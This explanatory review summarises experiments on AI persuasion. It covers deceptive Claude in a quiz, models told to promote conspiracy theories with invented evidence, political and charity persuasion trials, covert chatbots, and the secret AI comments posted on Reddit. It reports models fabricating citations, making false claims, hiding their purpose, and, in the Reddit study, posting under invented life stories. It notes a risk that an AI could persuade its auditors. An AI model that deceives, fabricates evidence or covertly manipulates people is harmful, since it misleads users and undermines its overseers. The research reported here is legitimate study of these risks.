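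Each participant received £5 for about half an hour. The researchers also paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most successful human persuaders (about one in seven), the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader (about one in fourteen), and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. These incentives were small, though better than most such experiments offer.

| Persuader | Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | Quiz takers were right | Change from working alone |
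|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Honest Claude | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Honest person | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Deceptive person | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Deceptive Claude | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Claude was more persuasive than people in both roles. The two middle columns don't match exactly because the researchers scored the forecasts against the trend in one and against what happened in the other.

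The 45.7% overstates deceptive Claude's effect. People who worked alone already chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so Claude's arguments added only about 15 percentage points. On the other hand, 12 of the 54 questions were so easy that more than 90% of people got them right alone. Without those, quiz takers chose deceptive Claude's answer 50.2% of the time and a deceptive person's 40.5%.

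### What each persuader was worth to a quiz taker

A quiz taker who gets seven of ten questions right alone would earn £7 if each right answer paid £1. (In the real experiment only the top scorers earned a bonus, so the results don't show the average effect on earnings.) With an honest persuader on all ten questions, the quiz taker could expect to earn about £8.20 if the persuader was Claude and £7.80 if it was a person. With a deceptive persuader, the expected earnings fall to £5.50 with Claude and £6.20 with a person.

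In the experiment, persuaders were honest about half the time. At that rate, our quiz taker would end up with £7 after talking to a human persuader, the same as with no persuader, and about 15p less after talking to Claude. If people kept responding the same way, Claude would have to be honest on more than about 55% of questions for the quiz taker to gain money by talking to it.

Quiz takers were still much more confident in their answers when they worked with Claude. Their confidence averaged 66.5% when they worked alone, close to their accuracy of 70.2%. With Claude, it rose to 78.9%, while their accuracy across honest and deceptive questions combined was just under 69%.

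Deception seems to have had a slightly larger effect than honesty (15.1 points against 12.2), but the difference could be due to chance. Honest persuaders also had fewer answers to change, since only about 30 in every 100 were wrong, while deceptive persuaders could target the 70 that were right.

The sensitivity measure d' allows a fairer comparison, if we count choosing the answer a persuader argues for as judging it right. People who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, which gives a d' of 1.06. People chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that, which also gives 1.06. With a human persuader, d' was 1.09. These are rough calculations from averages. Without the forecasts, where even an "honest" persuader could be wrong, d' was about 1.7 for people working alone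 and about 1.8 with either persuader.

Persuaders made quiz takers more likely to accept whatever answer they were arguing for, and quiz takers could barely tell from the chat whether the persuader was lying. When quiz takers resisted a wrong answer, it was mostly because they already knew the right one.

The same calculation helps separate skill at deception from general persuasiveness. Claude's lead over the human persuaders, measured in d', was about 0.16 when both were honest and 0.19 when both were deceptive, so Claude was more persuasive in both cases but had no special advantage when it lied.

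### Why Claude beat the paid persuaders

One reason is that Claude argued more. The cleaned chat logs contain 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from people, averaging 13, so Claude wrote between five and six times as many words. A person with a one-in-seven chance of £10 may get bored and not try very hard on the eighth question about comic strips, which isn't a problem with a model. This persistence is an advantage for anyone using a model to mislead people, but a professional salesperson or fraudster would probably have been harder for Claude to beat.

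Claude also sounded more certain than people did. Liu and colleagues found that people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, which used more words like "absolutely" and "completely".

The sample conversations show that Claude could easily make things up. One trivia question asked whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation, and Claude, which had to argue that it was, mentioned historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude made the false claim sound better supported by citing some early letters and the register of a monastery in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther". Some people were inventive too. One human persuader, arguing that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*, replied that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

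The experiment had no condition in which the persuader named an answer without arguing for it. Some of Claude's influence on the quiz takers may therefore have come from the recommendation alone, which accounted for much of the AI's influence in Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers chose Claude's answer about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. The gap fell by about one point with each further question, to roughly four points by the tenth, while the human persuaders' influence stayed level. Quiz takers didn't learn the right answers until the end, so they could catch a lie only if they already knew enough to recognize it. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident style backfired in those cases. Someone who hears a firm argument for an answer they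 know is wrong has good reason to doubt the next one, while a person who said "I think so" might just be mistaken.

The researchers then tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, on another 374 quiz takers, while 185 more took the quiz alone. They replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. On the trivia and invented-answer questions that both experiments shared, when DeepSeek was deceptive, people chose its answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Claude and 28.2% for the human persuaders. DeepSeek's overall success was reliably lower than Claude's, but the difference on deceptive questions alone was statistically borderline. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so the comparison between DeepSeek and people is across two separate groups of participants.

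### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed that earlier attempts to change people's belief in conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak and too general. Psychologists had long thought that evidence does little to change such beliefs because they satisfy psychological needs. In the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo discussed with each participant a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, and answered that person's own reasons for believing it. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

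The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell somewhat too.

In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the article. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the reduction still persisted at two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments, so the finding looks sound.

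The method also seems to work on theories that are only days old. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports two later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot had far less published evidence to draw on, and its task included acknowledging what was still unknown.

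### Talking people into them

Costello and co-authors then tried the opposite in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory in a chat that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again.

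The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that other researchers had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. Both models raised belief by about as much as they lowered it, so the truth had no advantage on average, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no visible difference.

The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

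| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |

These experiments had no control group that went without persuasion, so the changes within each group are less certain than they look. If people tend to rate a theory a few points higher the second time just because they have been thinking about it, the results slightly overstate the effect of arguing for the theory and slightly understate the effect of arguing against it. This problem doesn't affect the difference between the two groups, which was about 40 points for all three models, a very large effect for a short chat. But it does make it harder to say whether a given model was slightly more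 persuasive when arguing for the truth or for a falsehood.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the conspiracy theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, though the other three results show that many had not.

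Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to change someone's rating by a very large amount, such as 40 points or more. Truth also had an advantage when the researchers asked participants in the fourth experiment to write an imaginary social media post before and after the chat and say how likely they would be to share it.

After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to promote it rose by less than nine points, which could be chance, and Gemini had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about their reputation than about their private opinions. However, the posts were hypothetical, so participants did not risk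 losing followers.

### Misleading people without false statements

In the table above, Claude made by far the fewest false claims of the three models but raised belief at least as much as the others, so lying does not seem to be what makes these arguments persuasive.

The third experiment tested this by telling ordinary GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it took. The instruction made no difference to how well the model argued against conspiracy theories, but made it less effective at promoting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made little attempt to, and often argued against the theory once it began listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief, but only 64% as much as it did without the instruction.

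Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the model tried to persuade people using only true statements. It stressed suggestive facts and left out their context, which checking each statement would not reveal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* calls these tactics pragmatic distortion and omission. Even without this restriction, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

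### Correction and how long the effects lasted

Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the experiment.

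In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against the theory also had a second conversation of this kind. Their belief stayed low, so correction didn't simply push people back towards where they started.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, whereas people misled by a chatbot at home usually find out much later, if at all. It also came from an AI that had exact information about what the first one had said and why. Participants had just read a notice that they had probably heard falsehoods, and the design can't separate the effect of that notice from the effect of the second conversation.

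The researchers corrected everyone straight away, which was ethically right but meant they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Liu and colleagues didn't follow up with their quiz takers either. The effect in the 2024 study persisted for two months, but those people had given up a false belief, and we can't assume that a newly acquired one would last as long. It might fade as the person comes across contrary evidence, or grow if they start reading sites that support it.

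### What the targets knew

The warnings in both experiments were mild. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", but did not tell them that the partner would have to argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Claude's prompt, however, described the quiz taker as a consenting player who knew this. Participants in the conspiracy experiments read in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, but they had no particular reason to think that the AI was trying to mislead them.

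Knowing that they were talking to an AI didn't protect people much. The participants in the conspiracy experiments all knew, and 91% of Claude's quiz partners guessed that it was an AI, although its prompt told it to write casually and make typos. About half of those with a human persuader wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they chose their persuader's answers about as often as those who correctly thought they were talking to a person. Each group had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

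Liu and colleagues barred quiz takers from searching the web or using other AI tools, under threat of exclusion. The quiz needed this rule, but it took away people's best everyday defence. Anyone with a search engine could have settled the question about Darwin's ship in seconds. The 15-point loss of accuracy is therefore an estimate for people who must decide within three minutes from memory and conversation alone. Conspiracy theories are harder to check quickly, and participants in the experiments on them earned nothing for being right.

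How far people moved also depended on who they were. The researchers pooled all four conspiracy experiments and estimated the gap in belief between hearing arguments for a theory and hearing arguments against it. The estimated gap was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and people who used it often moved less. More education helped slightly. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

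## Political persuasion trials and contests with expert persuaders

Researchers could check the quiz answers and most of the claims about conspiracies. They can't check political opinions in the same way, because two people can disagree about the minimum wage without either being wrong about the facts. Someone who changes sides after talking to a chatbot hasn't necessarily acquired a false belief, though the chatbot may still have deceived them by making false claims, hiding its purpose or posing as a human. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether persuasion or manipulation caused it.

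### What made chatbots persuasive in the 2025 trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The models argued for 707 positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

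The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion 11.8 points further than the control condition did. An August 2024 version of about the same size moved it 8.6 points, and the much larger GPT-4.5 moved it 10.5. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion 6.1 points, about three points less than talking to it did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

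Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what makes a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added only 0.4, although many people worry about such tailoring. Instructions made more difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second program to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade most. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

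Most of these changes also increased the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions.

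The extra claims were often wrong. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers rated, 81% were accurate. But when the models had to argue with facts, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy shifted under four other changes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
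|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 percentage points |
| Telling the largest Llama to use fabricated information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 percentage points |

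The last row is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction to fabricate made only about one more claim in 40 inaccurate, and a difference that small could hardly have changed anyone's mind in either direction. The comparison across all conditions is more informative. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says much the same in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The inaccurate claims probably appear because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of good ones.

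People who talk to such a model still hear far more falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, so people would hear between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of roughly one. Under Park and colleagues' definition, each false claim that a listener accepts counts as deception, because the model made it to persuade. The trials measured support for policies, not belief in particular claims, so the number of falsehoods people accepted is unknown. Some of these conversations probably did deceive people, but the deception seems to have been a by-product of arguing at length, not the reason people changed their minds.

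### Conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the American participants first wrote an explanation of their preferences, which the model received, and then chatted with it for about six minutes. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. Effects in Canada and Poland reached about ten points.

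The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election took place that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after a model argued for that candidate than after a model argued for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate the model supported | Difference in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 percentage points |
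| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 percentage points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 percentage points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 percentage points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 percentage points |

These effects are large for politics. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. But as Rand himself pointed out, people may not vote the way they say they will a few minutes after a chat.

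This trial involved less concealment than most. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The models still made false claims, and they made more of them when arguing for right-leaning candidates. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand attributes this difference to less accurate right-leaning material in the training data.

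If falsehoods helped, that imbalance should have given the right-leaning candidates larger gains. Trump and Nawrocki gained less than their opponents and Poilievre gained more than his, but chance could explain all three differences. The candidates differed in many other ways, so these results can't rule out a small benefit from false claims, but there is no sign of a large one.

Facts and evidence, whether true or false, seemed to matter. Vanguard reports that chatbots told to avoid facts were far less persuasive. In Canada, intended votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation and by 2.5 when the model was told to avoid facts. Intended votes for the other Canadian candidate and the two Polish candidates showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of conversation, so the result is clearer for opinions than for votes.

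### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. The first experiment also compared the models with a campaign video made by people, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers measured the share of people who supported a policy at all, so their percentages aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale.

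The video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the minimum wage video, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

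The comparison shows what a campaign could gain by replacing one method with the other, but the conditions weren't equal. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and required the participant to reply, while the video lasted no more than a minute.

Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments. Grok was the least persuasive but still did better than the videos. Claude had also been at least as good as Grok at promoting conspiracy theories, even though a much smaller share of Claude's claims were false.

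Chen and colleagues also told the models to argue with facts, the instruction that had worked best in the British trials. This time it made no difference on average. It slightly increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4 but cut that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Contests with canvassers and champion debaters

Beating a short video or an online worker at persuasion doesn't take much skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against people who persuade professionally or competitively. The study, released in June 2026 and revised in November, covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

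In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated the proposal again. People in a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders came from several groups:

- Ordinary Prolific workers earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth received another £10.
- Tournament winners were the best tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers, whom the researchers had put through four elimination rounds.
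- Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for the contest and did about eight hours of paid research.

The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI.

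| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual did better than the AI either. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive person, a coached debater, scored an estimated four points below it. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

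For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed opinions, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance. Measured on the same basis, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

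### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and length. This eliminated the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

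The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, but the AI wrote more. It kept people talking for 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and they wrote about 280. The debaters may therefore have been a little more effective per word. The rules also prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of their messages, but a real campaigner has prepared answers to use.

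The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and after adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The models in the quiz experiment used more confident wording than people did, but these models used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the human persuaders, so confident wording doesn't explain the AI's lead here.

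*Just the Facts* (2026) complicates this explanation. It tested how well an AI could argue people out of conspiracy beliefs under various restrictions. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments weakened its effect considerably. Asking it for short replies cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its number of claims by a third, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. This may be compatible with the speed-limit result, since the speed limit removed two thirds of the claims and also made people wait. But the findings suggest that having some relevant evidence matters more than having as much as possible.

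False claims seem to have neither helped nor hurt persuaders much in the contests. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The quiz takers had been about as poor at telling from a chat whether their persuader was lying.

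### The experts were rivals, not targets

The debaters and canvassers competed against the AI to persuade lay people from Prolific. The contests show that an AI can shift an ordinary person's views more than a champion debater can, but nobody tested whether an AI could persuade a champion debater. Experts who argue well may not be any better at resisting arguments, though someone who has spent years taking apart weak cases might well ask harder questions than a typical participant.

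The contests give only weak evidence about how well AI persuades better-informed people. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But both groups were lay people, and a smaller lead doesn't show that the better-informed group moved less. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with harmful goals might persuade the people who audit it. To measure that, researchers would have to use auditors as the targets and let them check what the AI told them.

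### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain than the ratio, which is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

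This result goes beyond survey answers because participants gave up real money, though very little. Claude was told to describe concretely what a donation achieves. Donors could hardly check such details during a ten-minute chat, so the amounts raised don't show how truthful the appeal was.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. They gave those from the charity experiment a new bonus and found that, about four and a half months after the conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people donated. The effects on political opinions lasted slightly better. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

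### Hiding the AI and hiding its purpose

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether people resist an argument once they know an AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

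The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although over 90% of participants believed them. Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced the effect by at most about two points. Older people, though, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The flattering wording "expert AI model" may have softened any penalty. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors and chosen policies on which few people had firm views.

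Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, extended the test to conversations and separated the AI's identity from its purpose. All 1,500 British participants talked to the same chatbot and knew it represented a campaign for the policy. Its instructions, taken from the 2025 British trials, told it to use facts and not to reveal its goal.

| What participants saw | Shift in opinion |
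|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 points |

Even without the label, 98–99% of people recognised the chatbot as an AI, so the label added little new information. Hiding the AI would therefore have been difficult, and the contests with experts suggest that doing so might not have made it more persuasive. Participants in those contests didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They rated the slowed AI as more human than the fast one, but it persuaded them less.

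Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions changed their views only half as much as those who hadn't, which is the best evidence in any of these trials that hiding the purpose adds to persuasion. But the instructions revealed the position the chatbot would defend, how it would argue, and that it had been told to keep its goal secret. Some people may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. A notice saying only "this chatbot will try to persuade you" might have had less effect, and the voters in the Nature study changed their minds even though they knew that much.

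A warning about motives can also weaken honest arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among economists, with explicit instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive. It was less persuasive when people had heard that it was politically biased. As with warnings about lies, people may doubt everything more, so the fall from 12.6 points to 6.3 doesn't show that they recognized the false claims in particular.

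Shopping experiments give less reason to think that secrecy makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had chatbots promote certain e-books to 2,012 regular readers. One version came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, while another was instructed to hide its persuasive intent. Both led people to choose promoted books far more often than simply placing the books in search results did. The most successful version had neither the warning nor the instruction to hide its intent, and 61.2% of the people who used it chose a promoted book. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion may have to hold back its best arguments. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot's steering still worked on people who had correctly guessed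 which book it favoured.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers arranged all these conversations to persuade the people taking part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

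A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Of all the chatbots in these trials, the covert one hid its purpose most thoroughly and had by far the smallest effect.

The 21-fold difference does not show that openness makes a chatbot 21 times as persuasive, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Isolating the effect of concealment would require comparing covert and open versions of the same conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did something close to this and found that revealing the purpose halved the effect. The two results are consistent if secrecy makes a given argument more effective but gives a chatbot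 few chances to make it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment, because a successful covert campaign would leave few public traces.

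Campaigns that use AI openly or semi-openly have trouble getting people to talk. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at one Democratic firm says it sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterms and had just over 35,000 conversations with voters as a result, or roughly one for every 85 messages. If each conversation moved the voter's opinion by ten points, the average shift per message would be about a tenth of a point. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. A covert persuader would find it much easier to start conversations on a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds, like the one in the unauthorized Reddit experiment.

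## The unauthorized Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people ask strangers to argue them out of an opinion. Many of the comments included an invented life story. The members had not agreed to be studied and did not know about the experiment, so they had no experimenter to please. This makes the setting more realistic than that of any of the paid trials.

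*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous extended abstract, reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. That figure depends on which comments and people the researchers compared.

### How the forum and its deltas work

A user starts a discussion by posting an opinion and the reasons for it. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of that opinion, and the forum expects the poster to respond within three hours. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (the symbol Δ), usually adding a sentence or two about what changed.

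Users can award a delta for a small change of view. In one discussion shown in the abstract, a user argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. A commenter replied that this would breed resentment between colleagues and teach children that some subjects matter less. The user awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors the user had ignored, but did not say that the proposal was wrong.

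Deltas are rare. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, which contains 11,643 deltas among about 1.02 million comments, or 1.1%. The average post drew 50 comments and 0.57 deltas, so at least 43% of posts produced none.

### Choosing one comment from 16 drafts

The Zurich researchers first had a model screen out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because some of the writing models had learned nothing later than that. They then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

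- In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-style condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

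A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized replies. In every condition, the system produced 16 drafts for each post, and another model picked the winner by judging them in pairs in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes, typically around 15.

The abstract also says that a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers later told Reddit users that this review happened before posting. But in *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger quotes their original plan, which allowed the review "before or shortly after" publication. Munger also shows that they planned to delete any comment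 that was ethically problematic or recognizably AI-written, and to drop that post from the data.

### How often the comments earned a delta

The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time they wrote the abstract. They discarded those that somebody later deleted, leaving 478.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
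| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalization made hardly any difference. The gap of 1.2 percentage points between the personalized and generic comments could easily be due to chance. Information about the participant had added almost nothing in the British political trials either. The profiles don't seem to explain the AI's success, though much of the anger about the experiment was about the profiling of users.

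The community-style comments did about half as well as the others, and the gap is probably not due to chance. GPT-4o alone wrote those comments, while three models wrote the others, so the gap may come from the difference in models rather than from imitating the forum's style.

### The choice of human competitors

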